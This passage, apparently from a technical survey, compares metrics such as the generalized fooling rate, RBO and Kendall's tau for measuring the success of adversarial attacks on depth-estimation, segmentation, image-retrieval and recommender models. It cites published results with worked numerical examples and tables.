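The error metrics agree here only because the scene is flat. Changing a wall's predicted depth from 5 metres to 9 gives an absolute relative error of 0.8 and an RMSE of 4 metres. Changing it from 60 metres to 68 gives a lower relative error, 0.13, but a higher RMSE, 8 metres.

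Attackers can produce perturbations like C on real models. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020) computed a perturbation for each image that made the depth model Monodepth2 place the whole scene 5% or 10% closer or farther away. At the largest perturbation size allowed, the predictions came within about 0.5% of the intended depths. The GFR of these attacks would be close to 0%, although every distance in the scene is wrong in the same direction. The attacks could also rescale the scene by 30% with little error, which would give a GFR close to 100%.

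### The Monodepth results

The metrics also give conflicting results in practice. Mopuri and colleagues attacked two variants of Monodepth, one based on the ResNet50 classifier and the other on VGG. They used 10,000 KITTI training images for the data prior and tested on 697 KITTI street scenes. In the table, GFR compares the perturbed output with the clean prediction, and the other columns compare it with the ground truth.

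| Network and perturbation | GFR(threshold accuracy) | Threshold accuracy | Absolute relative error | Squared relative error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | – | 0.829 | 0.133 | 1.148 | 5.549 |
| ResNet50, no data | 21.3% | 0.688 | 0.201 | 1.810 | 6.603 |
| ResNet50, range prior | 47.6% | 0.460 | 0.319 | 3.292 | 9.064 |
| ResNet50, data prior | 24.3% | 0.708 | 0.380 | 10.278 | 10.976 |
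| VGG, none | – | 0.803 | 0.148 | 1.344 | 5.927 |
| VGG, no data | 15.3% | 0.704 | 0.192 | 1.802 | 6.626 |
| VGG, range prior | 22.7% | 0.658 | 0.212 | 2.073 | 6.994 |
| VGG, data prior | 21.3% | 0.714 | 0.355 | 9.612 | 10.592 |
| Average depth of the training set | – | 0.638 | 0.361 | 4.826 | 8.102 |

On ResNet50, the range-prior perturbation has almost twice the GFR of the data-prior one, but the data-prior perturbation is stronger by all three error measures. On VGG, the two GFRs are nearly equal, but the data-prior perturbation causes more than four times the squared relative error. A researcher who looked only at GFR would conclude that giving the attacker real training images made the attack weaker. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that which perturbation is better depends on the metric.

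Threshold accuracy against the ground truth also favours the range prior, so the choice of reference doesn't explain this reversal. It does explain a smaller one, in which the no-data perturbation lowers threshold accuracy slightly more than the data-prior perturbation on both networks, yet has a lower GFR. The data-prior perturbation changes more of the output, but probably more of its changes fall on pixels that were already wrong.

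The main reversal may occur because the range prior changes the predicted depth of many pixels moderately, like perturbation A, while the data prior changes that of a few pixels by a large amount, like B. The accuracies at wider thresholds allow a partial test. The next table converts them into the share of pixels whose predicted depth differs from the ground truth by at least a given factor.

| Network and perturbation | Factor 1.25 | Factor 1.56 | Factor 1.95 |
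|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 17.1% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| ResNet50, range prior | 54.0% | 38.9% | 28.3% |
| ResNet50, data prior | 29.2% | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| VGG, none | 19.7% | 7.8% | 3.6% |
| VGG, range prior | 34.2% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| VGG, data prior | 28.6% | 15.0% | 9.2% |

The VGG results fit the explanation. More pixels have depth errors above a factor of 1.25 with the range prior than with the data prior, but about the same share have errors above a factor of 1.95. Since the data prior still has a much higher RMSE, its largest errors must be far larger in metres.

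The explanation is incomplete for ResNet50, where the range prior puts more pixels beyond every threshold, including nearly three times as many beyond 1.95, but still has the lower relative error. The direction of the errors must be part of the reason. If the model had placed all the pixels beyond a factor of 1.25 too far away, the absolute relative error would be at least 0.283 × 0.953 + 0.106 × 0.5625 + 0.151 × 0.25, or 0.367. The reported value is 0.319, so the model must have placed some of these pixels too close, where the relative error can't exceed 1 however large the factor.

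Mopuri and colleagues also report a fifth metric that supports this, RMSE computed on the logarithms of the depths, which gives the same error to a prediction of half the true distance as to a prediction of twice that distance. On ResNet50, the range prior is stronger by this metric, as it is by threshold accuracy, at 0.640 against 0.402 for the data prior. On VGG, the data prior is stronger by this metric, at 0.390 against 0.364.

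### Comparison with an average depth map

Mopuri and colleagues also write that their perturbations push the networks' performance below that of a model that always predicts the training set's average depth. This is true only for some perturbations and some metrics:

| Perturbation | Worse than the average map | Better than the average map |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, range prior | Threshold accuracy, RMSE | Both relative errors |
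| ResNet50, data prior | Both relative errors, RMSE | Threshold accuracy |
| VGG, range prior | None | All four |
| VGG, data prior | Squared relative error, RMSE | Threshold accuracy, absolute relative error |

Under the no-data perturbations, both networks still outperform the average map on all four metrics. On ResNet50, each of the other two perturbations supports the claim on metrics where the other doesn't, so researchers could defend or reject the claim by choosing which results to report.

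### GFR at several thresholds

Computing GFR at a range of thresholds avoids depending on a single cut-off. At a threshold t, GFR is the share of pixels whose depth changes by a factor of t or more. The researcher can compute every value from the same stored outputs. For the flat wall, the results are:

| Perturbation | t = 1.1 | t = 1.25 | t = 1.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the pixels move to 13 m | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
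| B: a fifth of the pixels move to 40 m | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C: every pixel moves to 12.4 m | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plotted as curves, these values show how many pixels changed in predicted depth and by how much. Perturbation C is the worst if distances must be accurate to within 10%, and B is the worst if only large errors matter.

The area under a curve summarises it in one number. If the horizontal axis is the natural logarithm of t, starting at t = 1, the area equals the average absolute difference between the logarithms of the clean and perturbed depths. It is 0.28 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.13 for A, which is the same order as for the errors. But the area has no upper limit either, so it lacks the feature that made threshold accuracy suitable for GFR.

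Wu and colleagues studied several metrics, including a much stricter threshold accuracy that uses a factor of 1.25^0.125, or about 1.028. The 5% noise that gave a GFR of 33% at a threshold of 1.05 would give about 58% at that threshold, so a plot of GFR against t should include a curve for random noise.

Wu and colleagues identified another problem, which no choice of threshold solves. They distorted the true depth maps of 95 synthetic scenes in various ways, and asked people whether a sample of distorted and undistorted maps were correct. All the widely used metrics were far less sensitive than people to smooth surfaces becoming bumpy. An attack that made a flat road look rough could keep every pixel within a few per cent of its clean depth, and so have a GFR near 0% at most thresholds.

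Their proposed metric, RelNormal, responds to such bumps and has an upper limit. For each pair of small surface patches, it measures the angle between the patches in each depth map and takes the difference between the two angles. It then averages these differences over all pairs and divides by π, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting this value from 1 gives a score with R = 1, so the corresponding GFR is RelNormal itself. Perturbation C still gets 0%, because the wall is flat at both 10 and 12.4 metres and the angles between its patches don't change.

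### Extent and severity

Researchers can also report both how much of the map changed and how large the change was. This is common for patch attacks, in which the attacker places a printed pattern in the scene and the damage is mostly local.

In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that looks like a manhole cover and makes the road appear to contain a nearby obstacle. They tested it on Monodepth2 with simulated driving scenes. They measured severity as the average relative change in depth on the patch, and extent as the number of road pixels whose depth changes by more than 25%, divided by the number of pixels in the patch. Both measures compare the perturbed output with the clean prediction, as GFR does.

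A patch optimised only against the depth model changed the depth by 43% on average and affected a road area 2.39 times its own size. An ordinary manhole cover changed the depth by 3% and affected an area 0.02 times its own size. The two measures varied differently with the patch's distance from the camera, which a single number would not have shown. As the patch moved away, the change in depth fell steadily from 48% to 25%, but the affected area was largest at 2.8 metres.

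The 25% limit also differs from a factor of 1.25. This attack makes the road seem closer, and a pixel whose predicted depth falls by 25% has changed by a factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33. A pixel whose predicted depth falls from 10 metres to 7.8 therefore counts as changed under threshold accuracy but not under Suryanto and colleagues' measure.

### Measures used in recent attacks

Some recent attacks target stereo models, which work out depth from two cameras by estimating disparity, the horizontal shift of a point between the two images. Disparity is larger for closer objects. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports the share of an object's pixels whose estimated depth changes when an adversarial texture replaces a harmless one. As written, the formula counts any difference, however small, so it has the same weakness as a strict count of changed pixels. For attacks that make the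 object seem closer, the paper also reports the average shift towards the camera, which shows how large the changes are.

*DepthVanish* (2025) designs a patch to look much farther away than it is. It reports the average disparity error and the share of "bad" pixels, both measured against the patch's true position. A pixel is bad only if its disparity error is large and its estimated depth is at least a chosen multiple of its true depth. An attack that made the patch look closer would therefore raise the average error without producing any bad pixels. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also compares attacks by average disparity error, which doesn't show whether a patch looks closer or farther away.

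Results in *BadDepth* (2025) show that the measured damage from an attack can depend on the metric. The paper studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training so that it fails when a particular trigger appears, and checks whether the tampered models still work normally without the trigger. For the depth model BTS, an existing backdoor method called Badnet barely lowered threshold accuracy, from 0.955 to 0.952, but raised the absolute relative error by about a third, from 0.060 to 0.081.

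The attacker's loss matters for depth as it does for segmentation. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) attacks a depth model built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, by raising the average absolute difference from the true depths. This loss rises by the same amount for each additional metre of error, whether or not the pixel's predicted depth is already off by more than a factor of 1.25. The resulting perturbation is probably a better test of average error than of threshold accuracy. An attacker who wanted a high GFR would concentrate on pixels still within the threshold.

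Measures that cover the whole image can miss an attack on one object, even if they report extent and severity separately, as with the erased pedestrians in segmentation. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light onto real objects and made parts of them disappear from the predicted scene. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* measures attacks on a single object by the average predicted depth inside the object's outline. The attacker tries to raise the predicted distance of nearby cars and people to 100 metres, so a larger average means a more successful attack.

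### Unknown scale

A photograph of a room can look the same as a photograph of a dollhouse, so a single image doesn't fully determine how far away things are. Eigen and colleagues measured how much this matters. When they corrected only the average log depth of each prediction on indoor scenes, their network's RMSE on log depths fell from 0.28 to 0.22. They therefore proposed an error that ignores the overall scale. With gᵢ = log pᵢ − log dᵢ, it is

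scale-invariant error = average of gᵢ² − (average of gᵢ)²

This is the variance of the log ratios, so multiplying every depth by the same number doesn't change it. For the flat wall, the error is 0.31 for B, 0.017 for A and 0 for C. The order is different again, with C last because it only rescales the scene.

GFR compares a model's prediction under attack with its clean prediction, so it could detect an attack even when the clean prediction is far from the true depth. *UniMetric* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models of scene geometry on driving and roadside data. Eight of them placed at most 0.5% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, with absolute relative errors between 0.881 and 0.985. An attack could lower that accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, so a drop measured against the ground truth would make these models look almost perfectly robust. With GFR, if the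 model's scale is wrong by the same factor in both predictions, the error cancels out of the ratio between them at each pixel.

The depth scale doesn't cancel if it is arbitrary and differs from image to image. A perturbation might then multiply every depth by 1.3, and the generalized fooling rate (GFR) would be 100% even though the shape of the scene hadn't changed. The usual solution is to rescale one map to match the other before comparing them, but the choice of alignment method can completely change the result.

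Suppose a researcher multiplies each perturbed map of the flat wall by the factor that minimises the squared differences from the clean map. For A, the factor is 0.855, which turns 10 and 13 metres into about 8.6 and 11.1. Both are within a factor of 1.25 of the original 10 metres, so GFR falls from 50% to 0%. For B, the factor is 0.4, because the few pixels at 40 metres dominate the sum of squares. This moves the pixels at 10 metres to 4 and those at 40 to 16, so GFR rises from 20% to 100%. C's GFR stays at 0%, and its errors fall to zero. Matching the medians instead would leave B's GFR at 20%, since most of its pixels are still at 10 metres.

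Some models predict depth only up to an unknown scale and shift, so adding the same number to every depth gives an equally valid prediction. If we add 10 metres to both maps for perturbation A, the change from 10 to 13 metres becomes a change from 20 to 23. The ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.15, and GFR drops from 50% to 0%. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* excludes such models from its comparisons with the original prediction, because it isn't clear how to choose the scale and shift without the ground truth.

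For the remaining five models, the benchmark sets the median depth of the original prediction to 1 metre and aligns the other predictions to it. Of the benchmark's nine models, Depth Pro had the lowest error against the ground truth, but predictions from UniDepthV2 and MoGe changed less when the scene's lighting or materials changed.

Whether to align depends on what the output is for. Someone building a 3D model will often rescale it afterwards, so a change of scale does no harm. A car needs distances in metres, so alignment would hide the attack that Wong and colleagues carried out. They chose a version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs because its predictions have a definite scale, which let them study changes of scale.

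## Rankings

Mopuri and colleagues tested GFR on classifiers, segmentation models and depth models, but not on models that return an ordered list. Their formula still applies to a ranking if M measures how similar the model's list for the perturbed input is to its list for the unperturbed input. The choice of M matters even more than for depth, because list metrics differ by factors of hundreds on the same change.

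NDCG@10, a common measure of ranking quality, is an awkward choice for M because it requires a relevance grade for every item, and the clean list gives only an order. A researcher could grade the first ten clean items 1 and the rest 0, but other grades would be just as defensible and would produce a different GFR. Metrics that compare two orders directly don't need grades.

### Comparing two lists

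Top-k overlap is the share of the clean list's first k items that are still among the first k after the attack. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores order within the top k. Some researchers instead use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either top k. If an attack replaces one of the first ten items, the overlap is 9/10 and the Jaccard similarity is 9/11, so GFR is 10% with overlap and 18% with Jaccard similarity.

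Kendall's tau uses every pair of items in the list. A pair is concordant if both lists put the two items in the same order, and discordant if they don't:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau runs from −1 to 1. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that (τ + 1)/2 is the share of concordant pairs. Because tau can be negative, GFR is rescaled to (1 − τ)/2, the share of pairs whose order flips.

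Rank-biased overlap (RBO) computes the overlap at every depth d, from the first item alone to the whole list, and gives the most weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (overlap of the first d items)

*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.9 as the recommended value of p. The weights model a reader who starts at the top of the list and, after each item, continues to the next with probability p. The weight at depth d is the probability that she stops there. With p = 0.9, she reads ten items on average.

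On a long list the weights add up to almost 1, so R = 1. On a list of ten items they add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. Two identical lists of ten would have an RBO of 0.65, so with R = 1 the GFR would be 35% even without an attack. Setting R to 0.65 brings the GFR for identical lists to 0.

The metrics also give a random list different scores. With 1,000 items, each of the clean top ten has a 1% chance of landing in a random top ten, so the expected overlap is 0.01 and GFR is 99%. RBO with p = 0.9 is also about 0.01. With Kendall's tau, GFR is only 50%, because a random order flips half the pairs.

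### One promoted item and a shuffled tail

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 items, and an attack moves the last one to first place. Every other item moves down one place. The first result has changed, so GFR by top-1 is 100%. Only one of the original top ten items has dropped out of the top ten, so GFR by top-10 overlap is 10%. The promoted item has passed 999 others, so 999 of the 499,500 pairs have changed order, and GFR by pairwise order is 0.2%.

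If an attack leaves the first 500 places alone and shuffles the other 500, nobody who reads only the first few pages would notice. But about half of the 124,750 pairs among those lower 500 items flip, so GFR by Kendall's tau is 12.5%, more than 60 times the value for the promoted item. The table also includes two attacks on the top of the list and a complete shuffle.

| Change to a list of 1,000 items | Top-1 | Top-10 overlap | RBO, p = 0.9 | Kendall's tau |
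|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last item moves to first place | 100% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| First ten items reversed | 100% | 0% | 49% | 0.009% |
| First ten items trade places with the next ten | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.02% |
| Places 501 to 1,000 shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Whole list shuffled | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 50% |

Kendall's tau is lowest for the attacks that a search user would mind most. Replacing the entire first page flips 100 pairs, a tenth as many as promoting a single item from the bottom. Top-10 overlap does not change when the top ten are reversed, although the best result drops to tenth place. RBO is the only one of the four measures that orders these three attacks on the top of the list sensibly and also ignores the shuffled tail.

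RBO therefore suits a search page, where people start at the top and many never reach the end. The researcher can set p according to how far they usually read. When a recommender shows ten films side by side, the viewer sees them all at once and their order hardly matters, so top-10 overlap or Jaccard similarity is enough. Oh and colleagues add that the Jaccard score is faster to compute than RBO.

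Kendall's tau suits a full ordering in which every place matters, such as a housing waiting list, where the person in 800th place cares about being overtaken as much as the person in eighth. But if a council has 20 flats to give out this year, top-20 overlap is more suitable, because the immediate question is who is in the first 20.

### A classifier's ranking of labels

A classifier also produces a ranking, because it sorts all its categories by score before it reports the first. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, use this to extend the fooling rate. Their fooling rate at rank K counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the original label below the first K places:

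fooling rate at K = share of images whose clean label is not among the top K labels after the attack

With K = 1 this is the ordinary fooling rate. For larger K it is GFR with top-K accuracy as the metric and the clean label as the ground truth.

They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly, for values of K from 1 to 100. An attack called DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place. Almost always it just swapped the first two labels, because it searches for the smallest change that carries an image across the nearest boundary between categories. The area under the curve of fooling rate against K summarises the difference between attacks. A larger area means that the attack pushes the label further down:

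| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2016 universal attack | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The gap between DeepFool and PGD reflects their goals more than their power. PGD works within a max-norm limit of 10 and keeps raising the loss until its last iteration. DeepFool has no such limit and stops once the label changes.

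The two universal attacks are closer in purpose, and for them the area adds information that the fooling rate lacks. In the 2018 tests on CaffeNet, the 2016 attack had a higher fooling rate than any variant of GD-UAP. But GD-UAP has a much larger area on that network, so it probably erases more of the evidence for the original label.

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, had already plotted GFR, computed with top-k accuracy, against k. Two of them had worked on the original GFR paper. They also proposed two measures that use the ranks themselves. "Old label new rank" is the original label's rank after the attack, and "new label old rank" is the new top label's rank before it. Both are averaged over the images on which the label changed.

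FDA (feature disruptive attack) is their own attack. It tries to weaken the activations that support the current prediction and strengthen the rest, throughout the network. They compared it with three versions of PGD on VGG-16, which chooses among 1,000 labels:

| Attack | Fooling rate | Old label's new rank | New label's old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD against the predicted label | 99.9% | 308 | 57 |
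| PGD that favours the closest rival | 99.9% | 29 | 6 |
| PGD towards the least likely label | 93.8% | 218 | 540 |
| FDA | 97.8% | 455 | 433 |

The first two attacks have the same fooling rate, but one leaves the old label around 29th place on average and the other around 308th. FDA fools slightly fewer images than either, yet it drops the old label almost as far as a random order would, which is to about 500th place on average.

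The average rank of 308 could mean that the label fell to about 300th place on every image, or that it fell to second place on about 70% of them and nearly to last on the others. A plot of GFR against K would distinguish these cases.

### Disrupting search results and recommendations

Researchers who attack real ranking systems have mostly used other measures. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, computed universal perturbations for models that take a photograph and return similar ones. They write that the top-1 fooling rate can't be computed directly for retrieval, so they define a "dropping rate":

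dropping rate = (M on clean queries − M on perturbed queries) / M on clean queries

M is a standard retrieval score such as mean average precision, which is high when the relevant images come early in the list. The formula looks like GFR, but M compares each list with the ground truth, and the denominator is the model's clean score instead of the metric's range.

Dividing by the original score can make very different losses look similar. On one set of photographs of Oxford buildings, the attack lowered a ResNet-101 model's mean average precision from 86.24 points to 31.73. On a harder set of queries, where an AlexNet model was nearly useless even before the attack, it lowered that model's score from 10.43 to 4.06. The dropping rates are 63% and 61%, although the first model lost 55 points and the second lost 6.

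The results also show why the attacker's objective should match the model's output. Li and colleagues first grouped their photographs into clusters and optimised a perturbation to change a query's cluster, as one would attack a classifier. This perturbation had an average dropping rate of 24% on the ResNet-101 model, compared with 68% for one optimised to disturb the whole ranking.

Li and colleagues had no ground truth for their test on Google Images, so they compared the results for perturbed queries with those for the clean ones. Across 100 queries, 62.85% of the images that Google returned for the clean photograph were missing from the results for the perturbed one. This is effectively a GFR by overlap, though they don't call it that. However, it has no baseline. A live search engine may return somewhat different images when someone repeats a search or adds harmless noise, which could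 account for part of the 62.85%.

Oh and colleagues also use the clean list as the reference, but they perturb the training data instead of the inputs. They train a recommender, delete one interaction from its training data, such as a user's visit to a place, then retrain it and compare the two lists it produces for each test case. Their Rank List Sensitivity is the average similarity between these lists, measured with RBO and with top-10 Jaccard similarity. Subtracting it from 1 gives GFR for a change to the training data.

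Deleting one random interaction left the usual measures of quality almost unchanged. Across four recommenders, the share of test cases with the correct next item in the top ten changed by at most 0.0032. But the RBO between the old and new lists was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and sometimes below 0.6. Oh and colleagues explain that training rewards a model only for ranking the correct next item high, so it doesn't constrain the order of the other items. Measuring the drop in accuracy doesn't detect this kind of change, just as it didn't detect the pixels that noise moved from one wrong class to another.

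The size of the change is harder to judge. Oh and colleagues put the RBO of two random lists at about 0.5, but their formula with p = 0.9 gives about 0.01 for 1,000 items. Weighting all depths equally would give 0.5. An RBO of 0.75, or a GFR of 25%, is therefore either half or only a quarter of the way to a random order, depending on which weights were used to compute the published scores. Oh and colleagues found similar drops in top-10 Jaccard similarity, so the changes aren't confined to the tail of the list.

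They fixed the random seed, so without the deletion both rounds of training would produce identical models. This shows that the deletion caused the change. A useful baseline would be the RBO between two models trained on the same data with different seeds, because a recommender's owner already accepts that much variation every time she retrains it.

Their own attack, CASPER, chooses which interaction to delete. It links each interaction to the next one by the same user and the next one with the same item, then picks the interaction with the most others downstream. The table converts their RBO scores on Foursquare, a dataset of check-ins at places, into GFR:

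| Recommender | Random deletion | CASPER |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| TiSASRec | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| JODIE | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| LatentCross | 6.7% | 33.4% |

LatentCross has the most stable output of the four models, as measured by GFR, when the deletion is random, but the least stable when an attacker chooses it. LSTM is almost equally stable in both cases.

### Promoting one chosen item

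A seller who wants her product at the top of the results has no reason to disrupt the rest of the list, and doing so might expose her. In the example with 1,000 items, her attack succeeds completely, but GFR by Kendall's tau is only 0.2%. A larger GFR would not show whether her product had moved, so she needs to measure that product's rank.

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, measure an item's normalised rank, which is its place divided by the length of the list. They study two ways to change it. In a candidate attack, the seller perturbs the picture of the product, and in a query attack, someone perturbs the photograph the customer searches with. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) uses the same measure.

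On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, candidate attacks for a single query raised randomly chosen images from an average normalised rank of 50% to 2.1%. Attacks in the other direction lowered highly ranked images from 2.1% to 93.9%. These attacks used a size limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the 8/255 common in recent work on segmentation. With a limit of 0.03, the average rank rose only from 50% to 33.4%. Raising an image for several queries at once was also harder. With ten queries and a limit of 0.3, the average rank after the attack was 17.9%.

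Giving a rank as a percentage can make a promotion sound more successful than it is. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, so an average rank of 2.1% is around 210th place, which would be page 21 in a shop that shows ten products per page. A seller would want to know how often her product reaches the first page, and she can't work that out from the average.

Zhou, Niu and colleagues also measure how an attack affects the ranks of other items. A query attack changes the customer's photograph, so it can fill the results with unrelated products. They therefore add a term to the attacker's loss that keeps other highly ranked items near the top, and report those items' ranks separately. When they used the largest perturbation to raise the ranks of chosen items, the protected items stayed within the top 7.7% on average.

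GFR could measure the same side effects if the researcher first removed the chosen item from both lists. In the example with 1,000 items, the other 999 keep their order, so GFR would be 0% by every metric in the table. This result and the item's move from 1,000th place to first would together describe the attack completely. An attack that moved the item to first place by scrambling the other items would produce a high GFR for those items.

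Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who wants to put several items in a chosen order, such as five competing products in an order that suits one seller. They measure success by Kendall's tau between the perturbed list and the attacker's chosen order, rather than the clean list, so a high tau means that the attack worked. They prefer tau to a simple success rate because some orders are impossible. If a model places three products along a straight line and ranks them by distance from the query, no query can rank both end products ahead of the middle one.

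The target orders were random, so on average half the pairs were already in the desired order and tau began at 0. On pictures of clothing, with five items and a limit of 2/255, the attack raised tau to 0.286, putting 64.3% of the pairs in the desired order. With a limit of 16/255, tau reached 0.599 and the share was about 80%. Each pair that the attack moved into the desired order had to flip, so GFR by Kendall's tau over the five items was at least 14% with the smaller limit and 30% with the larger. It could have been higher, since an attack may also flip pairs that were already in the desired order.

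Real services rarely show the full list. JD SnapShop, a shopping service that searches by photograph, returned only 50 products, and ordinary tau is undefined when an item is missing from the results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues count every pair with a missing item as discordant. By this measure, an attack on ten products at JD SnapShop with a limit of 1/255 reached an average tau of 0.187. This means about 59% of the pairs were in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance.

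The same rule would give GFR a version of Kendall's tau that covers only the visible part of a list. If users see the first ten places of a 1,000-item list and the last item moves to the top, the tenth item drops out of view. This affects 9 of the 45 pairs among the clean list's first ten items, so GFR is 20%, compared with 0.2% over the full list.

The same choice of measure arises for recent attacks on text rankers. *The Ranking Blind Spot* scores the first ten results as a whole, while *One Word is Enough* tracks the altered document's position. The average number of places gained can mislead, because a climb from 1,000th place to 990th counts the same as a climb from 11th to first.

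## Other measures of attack success on the same outputs

GFR has several simpler alternatives, most of which compare the model's output with the ground truth. In the table, C is the model's score on clean inputs and P is its score after the attack, both on a metric where higher is better.

| Measure | Formula | What it requires | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-attack score | P | Ground truth | How well the model performs under attack |
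| Absolute drop | C − P | Ground truth, clean outputs | How many points the attack costs |
| Relative drop | (C − P) / C | Ground truth, clean outputs | What share of its performance the model loses |
| Attack success rate | Share of inputs that meet a condition | A score for each input, a threshold | How often the damage is bad enough to count |
| GFR | (R − M) / R | Clean outputs | How far the output moves |

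If a paper reports C and P, readers can calculate the first three measures, but not GFR or the success rate, which requires a result for each input.

### The IoU ratio

In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) used the IoU ratio, which is a network's IoU on attacked images divided by its IoU on clean ones, both computed over the whole dataset. This ratio is P/C, or 1 minus the relative drop. They adapted it from a measure for image classifiers because their networks differed in accuracy. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) uses the same ratio and calls it unreasonable to compare models' robustness by their absolute scores when their clean scores differ.

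Arnab and colleagues also found that models typically rank in the same order by IoU ratio and by post-attack IoU, so they left the post-attack IoU to their supplementary material. This agreement is expected because most of their networks had similar clean scores. The two measures also agree when the model with the lower clean score has the higher post-attack score, because that model has lost less in both absolute and relative terms. On Pascal VOC, for example, PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but a multiscale version of DeepLab v2 had a higher IoU under attack at every perturbation size they tested.

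The ratio depends on which clean score is the denominator. *DAPAS* (2019) tests a defence that passes each image through a denoising network before segmentation, and it always divides by the clean score of the undefended model. The ratio therefore includes any drop in accuracy caused by the defence itself. That drop was small here, since the defended model kept 97.4% of the original clean score. If a defence kept only 70%, the ratio would be 70% even if attacks had no effect on the defended model.

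### Four networks in three different orders

The 2018 segmentation results allow a direct comparison. The table shows how the four networks performed under the perturbation that Mopuri and colleagues optimised on images with less background. Scores and absolute drops are in points of mean IoU.

| Network | Clean score | Post-attack score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
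| FCN-Alex | 46.21 | 8.03 | 38.18 | 82.6% | 89.61% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 65.49 | 28.05 | 37.44 | 57.2% | 67.19% |
| DL-VGG | 62.10 | 27.41 | 34.69 | 55.9% | 66.68% |
| DL-RN101 | 74.94 | 39.00 | 35.94 | 48.0% | 56.61% |

GFR and relative drop both rank the networks, from most to least vulnerable, as FCN-Alex, FCN-8s-VGG, DL-VGG and DL-RN101. The ranking by post-attack score is the same except that DL-VGG comes second and FCN-8s-VGG third. Absolute drop ranks DL-RN101 third and DL-VGG last.

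The swap between FCN-8s-VGG and DL-VGG in the middle of the ranking means little, because the two networks differ by 0.64 points in post-attack score and 0.51 percentage points in GFR. A slightly better perturbation for either network could reverse the order.

The absolute drop makes the four networks look almost equally vulnerable. Its values span only 3.5 points, while the GFRs span 33. FCN-Alex scored only 46.21 before the attack and lost 38.18 points. DL-RN101 lost nearly as many points but kept more than half of its score. The absolute drop is fine for comparing two attacks on one network, but it understates the damage to networks with low original scores.

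Relative drop has a milder version of the same problem. A map that labels every pixel as background scores about 3.5 points on Pascal VOC, whichever network returns it. If an attack made both networks return this map, the relative drop would be 92% for FCN-Alex and 95% for DL-RN101.

### When relative drop and GFR agree

An example with pixel accuracy shows why GFR and relative drop rank the networks in the same order here. Suppose a model labels 600 of 1,000 pixels correctly, and an attack changes the labels of 80% of the correct pixels and 80% of the wrong ones without correcting any. GFR is 80%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 12%, which is an absolute drop of 48 points and a relative drop of 80%. GFR and relative drop are equal whenever an attack changes correct and wrong labels at the same rate and corrects none.

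Random noise, by contrast, changed 5% of the correct pixels and 17.5% of the wrong ones in the earlier example with the same clean accuracy, and it fixed some of the wrong ones. GFR was 10%, but the relative drop was only 0.8%.

Relative drop and GFR also rank the four networks in opposite orders under random noise. The drop is 1.1% for FCN-Alex, 1.6% for DL-VGG, 1.8% for FCN-8s-VGG and 2.0% for DL-RN101. So the two measures are interchangeable only when the attack is strong. For weak attacks, a researcher has to choose whether to measure lost accuracy or changed outputs.

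### Success rates with a threshold

An attack success rate counts the inputs on which an attack succeeds, so it requires a threshold for how much an output must change. Suppose attack A changes ten segmentation maps by 50% each, and attack B changes five maps by 90% and five by 10%. Both have an average GFR of 50%. If success requires a change of more than 60%, A succeeds on none of the images and B on half. If it requires more than 40%, A succeeds on all of them and B still on half. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing these results could make either attack look better.

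The choice of threshold doesn't matter for a classifier, because the GFR of a single image is either 0% or 100%. Every threshold in between gives the same success rate, which equals the average GFR.

For other outputs, the average and the success rates are still connected. Plot the success rate against the threshold, from 0% to 100%, and the area under the curve is the average GFR. For A, the curve stays at 100% up to a threshold of 50% and then falls to zero, which gives an area of 0.5. For B, it is at 100% up to a threshold of 10% and at 50% from there to 90%, so the area is 0.1 + 0.4, again 0.5. A single success rate is one point on this curve, and the average is the whole curve reduced to one number. (Fooling rates at rank K form a similar curve for a classifier's ranking of labels.)

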